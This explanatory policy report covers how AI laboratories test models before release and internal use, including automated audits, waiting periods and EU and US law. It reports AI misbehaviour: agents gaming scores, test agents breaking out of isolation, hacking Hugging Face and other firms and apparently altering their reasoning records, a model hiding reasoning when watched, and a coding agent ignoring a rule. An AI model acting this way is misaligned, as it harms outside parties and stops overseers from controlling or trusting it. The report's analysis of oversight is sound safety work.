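Later versions of Petri have mostly tried to make the tests more convincing. *Petri 2.0* (Anthropic, 2026) added 70 scenarios and new measures against evaluation awareness. Petri 3.0 followed in May, when Anthropic handed the tool to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). An add-on called Dish runs tests with the instructions and software that surround the model in real use, and the new version also includes Bloom. Anthropic has used Petri in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and the UK AI Security Institute uses it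 to test whether models would sabotage AI research.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Simulations and audits cannot count failures that never occur during the test. Erik Jones and colleagues proposed a way around this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), which Anthropic summarises as predicting risks after deployment from very limited test data. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so researchers can calculate the chance that a prompt will produce a particular harmful text, even if they would have to run the prompt millions of times to see that text once.

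Jones and colleagues made this calculation for a modest number of prompts and looked at the most dangerous ones. They found that the highest probability in a sample grows in a regular way as the sample gets larger, so they could extend the trend to many more prompts than they had tested.

Suppose the most dangerous of 100 prompts has a chance of 1 in 10¹⁰ of producing the harmful text, and the most dangerous of 1,000 has a chance of 1 in 10⁸. The exponent has fallen by a fifth, from 10 to 8. If it falls by a fifth again each time the number of prompts grows tenfold, it will be about 4.1 for the most dangerous of a million prompts, a chance of roughly 1 in 12,500. If customers sent prompts that dangerous 100 times a day, the harmful text would appear about once every four months. A tester who ran the 1,000 prompts once each would almost certainly not have seen it.

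The forecast depends on the trend continuing and on the tested prompts resembling those customers will send. It also works best when researchers can say exactly what harmful output they are looking for.

Williams and colleagues suggest combining deployment simulation with this and related work, including *Estimating tail risks in language model output distributions* (2026) by Rico Angell and colleagues. Testers would oversample the conversations most likely to go wrong, then correct for the oversampling. If a failure happens once in ten million conversations, but only within a risky 1% of them, it happens once in 100,000 risky conversations, so a million of those would contain about ten failures. If the testers misjudged which conversations were risky, they might find no failures and wrongly conclude that the model was safe.

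In March 2026, Anthropic published a method called abstractive red-teaming, which searches for whole categories of request that reliably make a model behave out of character, according to the company's list of its alignment research.

### Automated alignment researchers

Laboratories can also try to automate fixing the faults that testers find. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports giving this job to AI agents. It covers ten failures that public tests can measure: sycophancy, jailbreaks, obeying instructions hidden in data, power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty.

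For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the research literature, proposed a training method and used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes. It then received a score, shared the result with the others and tried again. The score was the share of the gap to a perfect result that the method had closed, so a method that raised a model from 40% to 70% had closed half the gap. The researchers combined three to five tests so that a method scored zero overall if it failed to improve one of them.

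Anthropic reports that the agents found methods that worked for all ten failures, closing between 26% and 96% of the gap. The leading methods also beat the untrained model on tests the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues paid the researchers $150 an hour, while an agent cost about $4 an hour in model use. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, less than the $1,200 for one researcher's eight hours, though the $960 excludes the cost of chips for training.

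Chen and colleagues warn against treating this as a direct comparison. The people submitted an idea and never saw how it did, whereas the agents could try again after every score. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts, and the best of many noisy scores is usually partly luck. The size of the agents' lead also depends on whether they are compared with the average human proposal or the best one. On deception, Anthropic reports that human proposals closed 20% of the gap on average and the agents about 85%, but the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal.

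The agents' repairs may have damaged the models' general ability. The researchers rejected any method that clearly did so, but with only 200 or 300 questions per test, a method could pass despite a drop of less than about 11 points. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, and by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. A laboratory would need to do more work before it could sell a model with that much damage.

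In an experiment more relevant to release schedules, researchers had Claude Sonnet 5 repair an early checkpoint of a stronger frontier model, Opus 4.8, from before most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training examples and closed 65% of the gap on a Petri audit. The released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%. At 60 hours a round, a 14-day test would have room for five rounds of repair.

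That estimate is optimistic because someone still has to check that each repair works outside the audit. Sonnet 5 used Petri scores to choose its training examples, and the researchers also judged the result with Petri. They did not test whether the improvement would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which might bring the old behaviour back.

Anthropic had published related work earlier in the year. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) introduced an agent that reduces sycophancy and political bias with little human help. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (Anthropic, 2026) examined whether models could help with the harder problem of supervising AI systems more capable than people.

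### Testing while the model is still in training

If a test takes minutes and needs little staff time, a laboratory can run it on every checkpoint. Suppose a model trains for eight weeks and the laboratory tests it weekly. If the rate of deception jumps between the fifth and sixth checkpoints, engineers can look at what changed that week and start repairs about two weeks before training ends. OpenAI has used deployment simulation during development to find blind spots in its other tests and guide repairs.

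Testing during training can shorten the final test by weeks by moving some of the work to when engineers are still building the model, though somebody still has to test the finished version. If the laboratory shares checkpoints, outside evaluators can also use them to prepare.

Frequent testing can also produce misleadingly good results. Chen and colleagues caught their agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those the agent had rerun the same method, hoping to score higher by chance. A laboratory can make the same mistake unintentionally if it tests ten checkpoints and releases the one with the best result. It should keep a separate set of tests for the chosen checkpoint and use them only once.

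### What automation can shorten

| Work | Published time |
|---|---|
| Rebuilding one small test with Petri | About 15 minutes |
| Designing and producing four behaviour tests with Bloom | A few days |
| Finding a repair that beats the best human idea | 6.4 hours on average |
| Repairing an early Opus 4.8 checkpoint | About 60 hours |
| Checking forecasts for GPT-5.4 against live use | Data collected until 21 days after release |

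A laboratory could fit the first four of these into two weeks, so it is hard to argue that testing for well-known faults in chat conversations, such as sycophancy or hateful content, must take months. OpenAI might have found the problem with its April 2025 update to GPT-4o in a day or two if it had used a sycophancy test of this kind.

Automation helps much less with jobs that take an agent several days, and Chen and colleagues worry about this themselves. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took about half an hour to train. If a failure appears only after days of work, an agent can try far fewer ideas, so alignment may improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback comes faster.

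The repair agents also can't work on a fault that nobody has learned to measure. Deployment simulation may reveal such a fault if it already occurs in ordinary conversations. Otherwise a person has to suspect that the fault exists and think of a situation that would trigger it. Months of testing would be most useful for this kind of investigation and for long agent runs.

### Judges with the same faults

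Laboratories often use their own models to judge their own models. OpenAI used GPT-5 to grade its successors, and Chen and colleagues used one Claude model as both auditor and judge. If the tested model and the judge learned the same bad behavior in training, the judge may fail to flag it.

Some evidence suggests that AI judges favour models from their own developer. In Anthropic's first Petri trial, GPT-5 gave other OpenAI models better marks for alignment than judges from Anthropic and Google did. Judges can also be inconsistent. When Anthropic had the same judge score the same conversations twice, the two sets of scores typically correlated at between 0.75 and 0.85.

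Using judges from several companies, as Anthropic did in that trial, should reduce favouritism. It won't help with a fault that all of them miss, and their agreement could give false confidence. Researchers can look for such blind spots by planting faults in models, and Anthropic has released AuditBench, a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours, for this purpose. It has also reported that its pre-release audits can catch a model trained to openly sabotage the company, though a model that sabotages in secret would be a harder test. People also need to read a random sample of the conversations that the judges considered harmless, because reading only the worst-scoring ones won't reveal what the judges overlooked.

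### Training towards the test

A laboratory that can run a test every day can also train a model until it passes. Chen and colleagues found that when agents improved a model on only one test, the gains did not carry over to other tests. Using several different tests and keeping one hidden worked better. But a hidden test stays useful only while nobody uses its results to choose between models, and a laboratory under pressure will be tempted to do so.

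Deployment simulation has an advantage here because outsiders could eventually check its forecasts. If OpenAI published an expected rate of deception before each release and the measured rate three weeks later, it would gain little by training the model to do well only in the simulation, because the measured rate would then be higher than the forecast. This check would work only if the graders could recognise the deception and someone outside the company could verify the count.

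### Faster tests, earlier releases

In 2025, OpenAI answered complaints about its short testing periods by saying that automation had made its testing more efficient. Releasing a model sooner is fine if a faster test finds the same faults. The danger is that a laboratory moves the release date forward by all the time it saved, and then has to fit the work it could not speed up into the time that remains.

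Suppose a laboratory spends 20 days testing a model, 12 on routine checks and eight on a single long agent run. Automation cuts the routine checks to two days. The laboratory can now release the model after ten days with the same evidence as before, or keep the 20 days and do two long runs, with two days left to read the records. A 56-day release cycle leaves time for either, but the laboratory may choose the ten days if a rival launches a model.

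## Should a model be tested before the laboratory itself uses it?

A laboratory can delay a model's public release without delaying its own staff's use of it. Anthropic began using the first version of Claude Mythos internally on 24 February 2026, and four months later the public still did not have it (AI Futures Notes, *Beware delaying public deployment*). An outside evaluator who received the model in early May would have had it well before any public release, but ten weeks after the staff. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect companies to use the most advanced future systems internally first, so this order will probably remain normal.

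### Harm without a release

In January 2025, METR compared AI models with ordinary consumer products. Carmakers crash-test cars before selling them because the danger is mainly to users. Similarly, testing an AI model just before release makes sense if most of the risk comes from malicious customers or mass use. But a powerful model can also harm outsiders before release, through theft, misuse by an employee or the model's own actions. Testing helps with some of these dangers more than others.

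Testing a model before internal use does little about theft. Someone who steals the model's weights can run it without the developer's filters, however well it did in testing. The risk lasts as long as the weights exist, even if nobody at the company is using the model. METR therefore wants laboratories to secure their computers before they develop more powerful models, and to forecast each model's abilities and not build it if their protections would be inadequate.

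Tests can help a laboratory decide which employees should have access to a model. Researchers often work with "helpful-only" versions, which lack the public model's guardrails and could be misused by a malicious insider, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*. Testing only the customer version would reveal little about that danger.

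Testing before internal use is most valuable when a model might act on its own. Such a model could sabotage the research it helps with, for example by changing a few figures or steering researchers towards a false lead. Claude already writes most of the code that Anthropic merges, so such sabotage could affect the next model before any customer had used the current one. A test just before release would come too late to prevent that.

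Models can also misbehave during training, before there is a finished version to test. METR wants laboratories to at least test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use, but also to monitor models inside the company and disclose how they manage the risks.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The main evidence for METR's argument came a year and a half later. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. The evaluation used GPT-5.6 Sol, without its guardrails, and a more capable model that OpenAI had not released. Sol had gone on sale days before, but customers never had access to the version in the test.

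In an independent investigation published on 26 August, METR found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI believed it had isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the agents also breached a second company.

Early reports described the attack as cheating because Hugging Face's database contained the answers to the test. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked, and less to steal the answers.

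That finding is less certain than the dates and numbers because investigators had to infer the motive from the agents' records. Sam Manning of GovAI, a think tank, told reporters that the agents had tried to modify the transcripts of their own reasoning. His colleague Alan Chan called the AI tools that investigators used to review the records "super, super unreliable". Even if METR is right, the finding isn't very reassuring, because it would mean that hundreds of agents attacked an uninvolved company merely to learn how they were being graded.

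Anthropic also disclosed in July that Claude models had broken into three companies during its own tests.

The attack happened during testing, which is meant to come before any risky use. A test is itself the first use of a model, so testing it before staff use it cannot make that first use safe. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who now works on standards for controlling AI, told Transformer it was as if an airplane had crashed during a test flight onto people who weren't even passengers.

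OpenAI had "intentionally not enabled" its safeguards for the evaluation. Switching off some of them is reasonable, because a laboratory can't measure how well a model hacks if the model refuses to do it. But the laboratory can switch off the refusals and still keep a separate monitor running and the test environment isolated. OpenAI's monitoring failed to flag what the agents were doing, and Gioino reports that Anthropic ran its tests without the monitoring it uses on public versions.

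A safer approach would be to check the containment first, then test how the model behaves with its safeguards on, and only then remove its refusals to measure its full ability. Someone outside the test should be able to stop it at each step. This approach delays the first result on dangerous capabilities, which is a real drawback if that result would have led the laboratory to tighten security sooner. In the meantime, a small capability test with no network connection could provide a warning.

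### Reviews before staff get the model

OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal deployment. Thezvi reports that the company's four outside assessors are starting with alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. Their work could therefore inform that review for later models.

In 2025, Anthropic described a plan to audit a model for signs of misalignment both before using it for internal research and before releasing it externally. If the company found any, it would look for the cause, go back to an earlier point in fine-tuning and try again. It would roll out the model only once the model appeared well aligned, and would keep monitoring it afterwards. If attempts kept failing in the same way, Anthropic would change its plans and try to explain why the problem seemed intractable.

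The plan makes internal use depend on a result, so the wait could be a week for one model and three months for another. A company that wants to use its best model soon has a reason to decide that the latest attempt is good enough. In November 2026, Anthropic postponed what The Straits Times calls the "full internal deployment" of one frontier model. It is hard to judge how much this reduced the risk without knowing how many people could already use the model, or for what.

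Chan told reporters that the models inside laboratories "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing". He did not link this to a particular incident or company. He also complained that published evaluations may not reflect how a model was used, a problem that applies to any review before internal deployment. A test of how a model answers questions is poor evidence of what it will do when it is allowed to edit the company's code.

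Keeping staff away from a model for long may also delay the discovery of faults that tests miss. OpenAI's long-running model of July 2026 passed the existing tests, and its faults appeared only when staff gave it real work. AI Futures Notes says internal use may help a laboratory assess alignment, but recommends trying a model in lower-stakes settings than AI research. A company could give a few dozen employees the model for ordinary work, with live monitoring and narrow permissions, then add people and permissions as evidence accumulates.

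A laboratory should test a model before its staff use it widely, but it does not have to finish every test before anyone uses it. It should finish the longest tests before using the model for the most consequential tasks, such as working on the laboratory's security systems or training the next model.

### Whether customers should get it first

AI Futures Notes goes further, suggesting that delaying public release may do harm unless the laboratory also slows development and internal use. The main risk it describes is that a misaligned model will help design its successor. If researchers let a model automate their work, its goals may shape the next model's goals, and that next model may be capable enough to hide its faults or outmanoeuvre the people trying to stop its release. Testing the successor just before its release would then be too late. During the delay, the public and governments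 would also have no experience with the models making these decisions.

The essay therefore argues that if a model can fully or almost fully automate AI research, it is better to release it to the public before the laboratory uses it for its own AI research. Laboratories usually do the reverse. Releasing the model first would also let a laboratory spend three months examining it for research use without keeping customers waiting.

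The argument is weaker for models that could help someone build a biological weapon. The essay concedes that delaying public release probably reduces misuse in the short term, and it calls its recommendation tentative. It also says release speeds up AI research elsewhere, because rivals can use the model or train on its outputs, and that this is plausibly the biggest drawback.

Both risks matter, so a single release date for all users is a poor compromise. A model that is bad at biology but good at research could go to customers fairly early and to the laboratory's own researchers later. If a model would be dangerous in a criminal's hands, customers might have to wait longer for it than a small, closely monitored security team.

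### Anthropic's 14 days and the proposed 60 to 90

Two recent plans would delay only the use of a new model in AI research. They respond to the risk of recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which help build better ones in turn. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five principles for a law, including a speed limit on this process. Amodei is most worried about "full" recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors with no human intervention or understanding. He says AI can't do this yet but may be able to soon.

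Amodei announced the 14-day trial on 30 November 2026 in the same essay. The terms below come from The Straits Times, Tech Trenches, and the passages that Lifland (2026) reproduces in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*.

| | Anthropic's trial | Amodei's proposed law |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 14 days; Anthropic may increase it | 60 to 90 days at first; a qualified agency could increase it substantially |
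| Models covered | Each model that advances the frontier | Frontier models with significantly greater capabilities |
| Start of the wait | End of training | Once the company has developed the model |
| Blocked use | Research to advance upcoming models | Enhancing the capabilities of future frontier models |
| Safety research | Explicitly exempt, along with alignment and security work | Not blocked unless it also enhances capabilities |

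Neither plan by itself delays sales. A laboratory could release a model on the day training ends and still comply with either plan, if it had met its other obligations.

The effect of a waiting period depends on how often new models appear. The next table assumes one every 56 days, as at OpenAI. For each waiting period, it shows which models researchers could not use and how far the frontier would advance, in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The last row shows a much longer period of about nine months.

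| Waiting period | Models closed to researchers | Advance at 15 points a year | Advance at 29 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | The newest, for 14 days in every 56 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| 60 days | The newest always, the one before it for 4 days in 56 | 2.5 | 4.8 |
| 90 days | The newest always, the one before it for 34 days in 56 | 3.7 | 7.2 |
| 270 days | The newest four always, the fifth for 46 days in 56 | 11.1 | 21.5 |

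Under the 14-day rule, researchers could use the newest model three-quarters of the time. Under a rule of 60 days or more, they would always work with an older one, and testers would have the whole time between two releases to study a model before it could help build others.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, used the group's model to estimate how much each plan would slow development. A 60-to-90-day rule that began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that could do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. A 14-day rule would delay these milestones by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively.

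These are medians from very wide ranges, and Lifland calls the assumption about small improvements generous. He still welcomes the trial, partly because it lets a company practise the method. His group had earlier proposed similar delays, called "deployment lags", and recommends a longer period than Amodei does.

### What testers can learn in 14 days

Fourteen days include ten working days. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods, according to miclchen. Testers who already have a good set of tests could still run most of them in fourteen days, and they could finish one eight-day agent run with six days left to read the records. They probably would not have time to find an unfamiliar fault, build a test for it, retrain the model and check the repair.

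Amodei's stated purpose is more modest: he says even a limited delay prevents a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation. The delay can do that without any testing. For it to help with alignment testing too, Anthropic would need to say which tests must finish by day 14 and what happens if one goes badly. Otherwise researchers could start using the model on day 15 with a serious result still unresolved.

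thezvi makes a similar objection to Amodei's proposal for mandatory tests. The major laboratories already test their models and bring in outsiders, thezvi writes, but this does not give the tests any teeth. A fixed wait has some force because it holds even when everyone is optimistic about the model. A review with the power to extend it would have more.

### Using the new model for safety work

If a model is unusually good at finding security holes, it would be odd to forbid the security team to use it for two weeks. Exempting the team from that wait also provides evidence about the model, because a real bug in the company's code looks less like a test than a staged one. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, reports that OpenAI's Astra wrote down much less of its reasoning when told someone was reading it, so observing models at ordinary work could be valuable.

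The exemption still leaves two gaps. One is that safety research often also improves capabilities. Suppose the alignment team uses the new model to find tasks on which models cheat during reinforcement learning. Once engineers correct those tasks, the next model learns to solve them properly and becomes both more honest and more capable. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic decides for itself whether such work counts as safety or capabilities research.

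Safety work can also give an untested model access to the systems that are supposed to catch it. A model that wanted to avoid detection would be well placed to do so if its job were to improve the company's monitoring software. On this view, some of the exempt work is riskier than the blocked work. Anthropic could reduce the danger by having staff and an older model check any monitoring code the new model writes, and by keeping the new model away from the detectors used to judge it.

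Tech Trenches also compares the 14-day rule to the written instructions its author gives to coding agents. One agent twice ignored a rule written in capital letters, and the author concluded that only restrictions built into the software are binding. Anthropic's rule is addressed to people, who may be more reliable, but software could help them follow it too. The system that gives employees access to models could block capability teams from using the new model until day 15 and record every request from an exempt project.

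### Choosing the checkpoint that starts the clock

A rule that makes a laboratory wait after training ends must define when training ends, because a laboratory can save hundreds of checkpoints and continue post-training for months. If the rule covered only the final version, researchers might use a nearly finished checkpoint during the last weeks of training and put it aside when the wait began. If every small change restarted the wait, a model that engineers updated once a week would never complete a 14-day wait.

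Amodei's wording for the law limits the wait to models with "significantly greater capabilities". Trivial updates therefore don't restart the wait, but a laboratory could release many small improvements that each fall below the threshold. Regulators could prevent this by applying the threshold to the total improvement since the last model that completed its wait.

An auditor could settle arguments over dates without holding a copy of the model. The laboratory would send the auditor a fingerprint of the checkpoint, a short string of characters calculated from all its parameters. Changing even one parameter would produce a different fingerprint. If the wait began on the day the auditor received the fingerprint, and researchers could use only checkpoints registered this way, the laboratory would gain nothing by reporting late.

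The laboratory could still register dozens of early checkpoints, so that whichever one it chose had already completed its wait. This would be fine if testers examined those checkpoints during the wait, but waiting without examining a model adds little evidence about it. The fingerprint also doesn't show which model researchers are running. To check that, the auditor would need access to the laboratory's computers or reliable records from them.

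A waiting period can't be verified by satellite or other distant observation. The New Indian Express recalls that the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, where other countries could not detect them from a distance. Similarly, a data centre where a model is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions, so anyone verifying the wait has to work inside the company. METR's six embedded employees at Anthropic are in a good position to try. Their findings would be more convincing if Anthropic also let them publish the start and end dates of each wait.

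### If rivals do not wait

A laboratory that waits to test each new model before using it, when its competitors don't, loses some research speed. The loss depends on how much better each new model is at research. Suppose a new model arrives every 56 days and lets researchers work 10% faster than the previous one did. A laboratory that waited 14 days each time would lose the equivalent of about eight days' research a year. It would lose about 35 days with a 60-day wait and about 51 with a 90-day wait, before counting the effect of each delay on later models.

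Eight days is a short delay for a company whose lead is usually measured in months, but 51 days could be a large part of that lead. This may explain why Anthropic recommended 60 to 90 days for everyone but chose 14 for itself. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself, CEO says* attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors. Rodriguez notes that OpenAI's 2025 safety framework allows the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable protections.

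The wait has another drawback if the laboratory releases the model before it ends. If Anthropic put a model on sale on day five but kept its own researchers from using it until day 15, rivals with ordinary customer accounts could use it to speed up their research for ten days before Anthropic could. The company could delay the release, or it could block customers from using the model for frontier AI research, which AI Futures Notes says Anthropic has begun trying to do. A law would have to state whether the wait applied to everyone or only to the developer.

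American legislation would not bind Chinese laboratories. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead, and so would probably require an agreement with China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* is more optimistic about the United States acting alone. It estimates that Chinese laboratories are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. On that view, limits on American research, including limits on using AI to automate it, would reduce the lead but probably not eliminate it.

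The two positions are partly compatible because they concern different amounts of delay. In Lifland's model, even a 90-day wait before each research use postpones the automation of AI research by only about two months, well within a six-month lead. If Lifland is right that safety takes years, the American lead would run out long before a waiting period provided enough time.

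## Do laws and standards guarantee time for testing?

A law can require a laboratory to test a model without giving the testers enough time to do it well. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to guaranteeing that time, but it gives at least 20 business days only as an example of an appropriate period for most tests. The American state laws mainly require companies to disclose what they have done.

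### Who has to follow the European code

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, which is binding, requires companies that offer the most advanced general-purpose models in Europe to evaluate them and reduce "systemic risks", dangers large enough to affect society as a whole. The EU's code of practice is a voluntary way to show compliance. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta and the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek are not on the list. They must still obey the Act if they offer such models in Europe, but they can try to show compliance in other ways.

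Before signatories of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) put a model on the market, they must identify its risks, analyse them with tests and other evidence, and decide whether they are acceptable. If the risks aren't acceptable, the signatories must add protections and repeat these steps.

The duty covers alignment testing as well as capability evaluation. Every signatory must assess four risks, one of which is loss of human control, and the listed sources of risk include misalignment, power-seeking and collusion between models. The kind of flattery that OpenAI found in GPT-4o is less clearly covered, though the code mentions public mental health as a consideration.

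### How firm are the 20 business days?

The code requires signatories to give their testers enough time to design, debug, run and analyse the tests properly. It gives at least 20 business days as an example of a period "appropriate for most systemic risks and model evaluation methods". The requirement covers a signatory's own testers and, through another clause, external evaluators.

The glossary strengthens this by defining "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary" for assessing or reducing the risk. A company that gave its testers five days would therefore have to explain why its case was unusual. But its lawyers could use the words "for example" and "most" to justify a shorter period. The code also doesn't require the 20 days to fall after training ends, so a company could have testers use them on an early checkpoint.

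AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, contains a similar figure. As miclchen quotes it, at least 20 business days are "often necessary" for assessing "substantially novel systems", a narrower wording that leaves out minor updates. An evaluator can cite the standard when negotiating for time with a laboratory, but the laboratory can refuse.

Twenty business days is 28 calendar days, half of a 56-day release interval. A laboratory that released a model every 56 days could meet the European figure and have no model under test for half of each cycle. If it released a model every 28 days, as OpenAI once did, its testers would always have one model to test. In 28 days they could run three eight-day agent tasks in a row. A 90-day test would need about 64 business days, more than three times the European figure.

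Outside evaluators have often had far less than 20 business days. Apollo Research had three days with GPT-6 Astra, though that alone doesn't prove that OpenAI broke the code, because other testers may have had longer. METR's time with GPT-5 is the longest recent window on record, and it reached 20 business days only if counted from first access to release.

A signatory can also release a model without any external evaluation if the model is about as safe as one the company has already assessed, or if the company looked early for qualified evaluators and couldn't appoint any. Samwald and colleagues suggest a public call lasting 20 business days as an adequate search. A laboratory could therefore advertise for four weeks, find nobody and release the model, provided it took the extra uncertainty into account. Few organisations evaluate models externally, so a failed search is quite possible.

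The code gives outsiders more opportunity to test a model after release. Signatories must generally provide free access to the released model, to its written reasoning if available, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. They can't normally delay publication of the findings for more than 30 business days. An evaluator could use this access to run a three-month test, but customers would be using the model throughout.

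### Reports and updated models

By the day a new model goes on the market, a signatory must send a report on it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules for general-purpose models. The report explains why the company considers the risks acceptable and includes at least five randomly chosen samples from each relevant test. It also describes the access and other resources that testers had, so the AI Office should be able to compare the time they were given with the 20-day figure.

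A company acting in good faith may send the full report up to 15 business days late if it supplies a shorter one in the meantime. On a 56-day cycle, the AI Office could receive the full evidence three weeks after a model's release and five weeks before the next.

The company must also finish a new assessment before it releases further post-training or new tools that will change a model enough to undermine the earlier case for its safety. It must update the report on its most capable models every six months, with some exceptions. One applies when a more capable model is less than a month away, which will often be true of a company that releases models every few weeks.

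The code lets a company skip external evaluation of an update that is about as safe as an earlier model, provided the earlier model qualifies as a "safe reference model". The company must foresee no materially different danger from the update, and the update must score no higher than the earlier model on lightweight tests of the relevant risk, apart from minor gains that don't materially increase the risk. A much more capable model would have trouble qualifying.

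The reference model must normally have gone through a full assessment. This partly prevents a company from comparing each update only with the previous one while small changes add up. But any model that was on the market before the code appeared in July 2025 can serve as a reference without such an assessment if the company has no good reason to think the model's risks are unacceptable.

### Does internal use count?

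The code defines "use" to include a company's use of its own model. A signatory may continue to develop or use a model only if it has judged the risks acceptable. Its report must describe how the model has helped to build or test other models. The signatory must also run lighter tests throughout the model's life, for example when more people get access.

Those lighter tests don't have to meet the standards that include the 20 business days. The code requires the full assessment before the model goes on the market, so staff could use a model for months before anyone did one. If the company never sold the model, it might never have to do a full assessment.

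European politicians also disagree about what the Act covers before release. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the law, argue that it does "not apply to the research, testing or development phase". The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* reports both this argument and the Commission's reply that it can enforce the law from the testing phase if a company suffers a loss of control that affects the EU's internal market.

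The disagreement began to matter in practice after several laboratories' models broke out of tests. On 18 September 2026, Google reported that a Gemini model had got into the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, reports that legal experts question how far the EU's powers reach in such cases. Even on the Commission's reading, the power applies only once something has gone wrong, so it doesn't give testers more time beforehand.

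### What the Commission can do

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself, order corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, and the Commission can evaluate models before release, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The Commission can also cut off a company's access to the European market, AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reports.

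The Commission can therefore stop a model, but a company doesn't need its permission to launch one. Under the code, the company decides whether the risks are acceptable. Unlike an aircraft maker, which has to wait for a certificate, an AI laboratory can release its model and defend the decision afterwards.

Companies have until August 2027 to make models released before 2 August 2025 comply with the EU AI Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after that cut-off, so neither it nor its successors qualify for the extra time.

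The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to the 24th, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to the 29th. One set of questions covered security, independent external evaluations and monitoring after release. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can conduct its own evaluation of the model.

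In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about their safety incidents and how they had changed their practices. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission also asked about claims that new models are becoming harder to monitor. That month, several civil-society groups and researchers wrote to European leaders, saying that the strictest duties depend on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to check evaluation results itself.

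That would take more people. The AI Office has about 125 staff, and Benifei thinks this is nowhere near enough. The office also needs access to the models. The New Indian Express reports that the EU waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos after American export control orders, and an unnamed EU official admitted that this could happen again. If OpenAI kept to a 56-day cycle, a regulator that waited two months for a model would get it after OpenAI had released its successor.

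### American state laws

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with very large amounts of computing power. Each must publish a safety framework and follow it. When a company releases a new or substantially modified model, it must also publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved.

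SB 53 lets a company choose its tests and how long they last. A company that commits to two days of testing in its framework can comply by testing for two days and disclosing the results. The framework must also explain how the company manages catastrophic risks from its internal use of its models, and the company must regularly send the state summaries of its assessments of those risks. But the law gives no official the power to hold back a model because testers need more time.

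California's penalty is at most $1 million per violation. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes that in about every 26 minutes, and its fine in Europe could be $600 million. A fine as small as California's is unlikely to persuade anyone to postpone a launch by a month, though the attorney general's involvement and the bad publicity might matter more.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes that moved the law towards disclosure requirements like California's. The earlier version would have provided a legal reason to stop a release, but it did not specify how long testing should last.

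Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* groups it with the California and New York laws as transparency legislation, which requires developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests and to report critical incidents. Anthropic supported all three. Disclosure can still help testers indirectly, because a company may be embarrassed to publish that it gave an evaluator only three days for testing.

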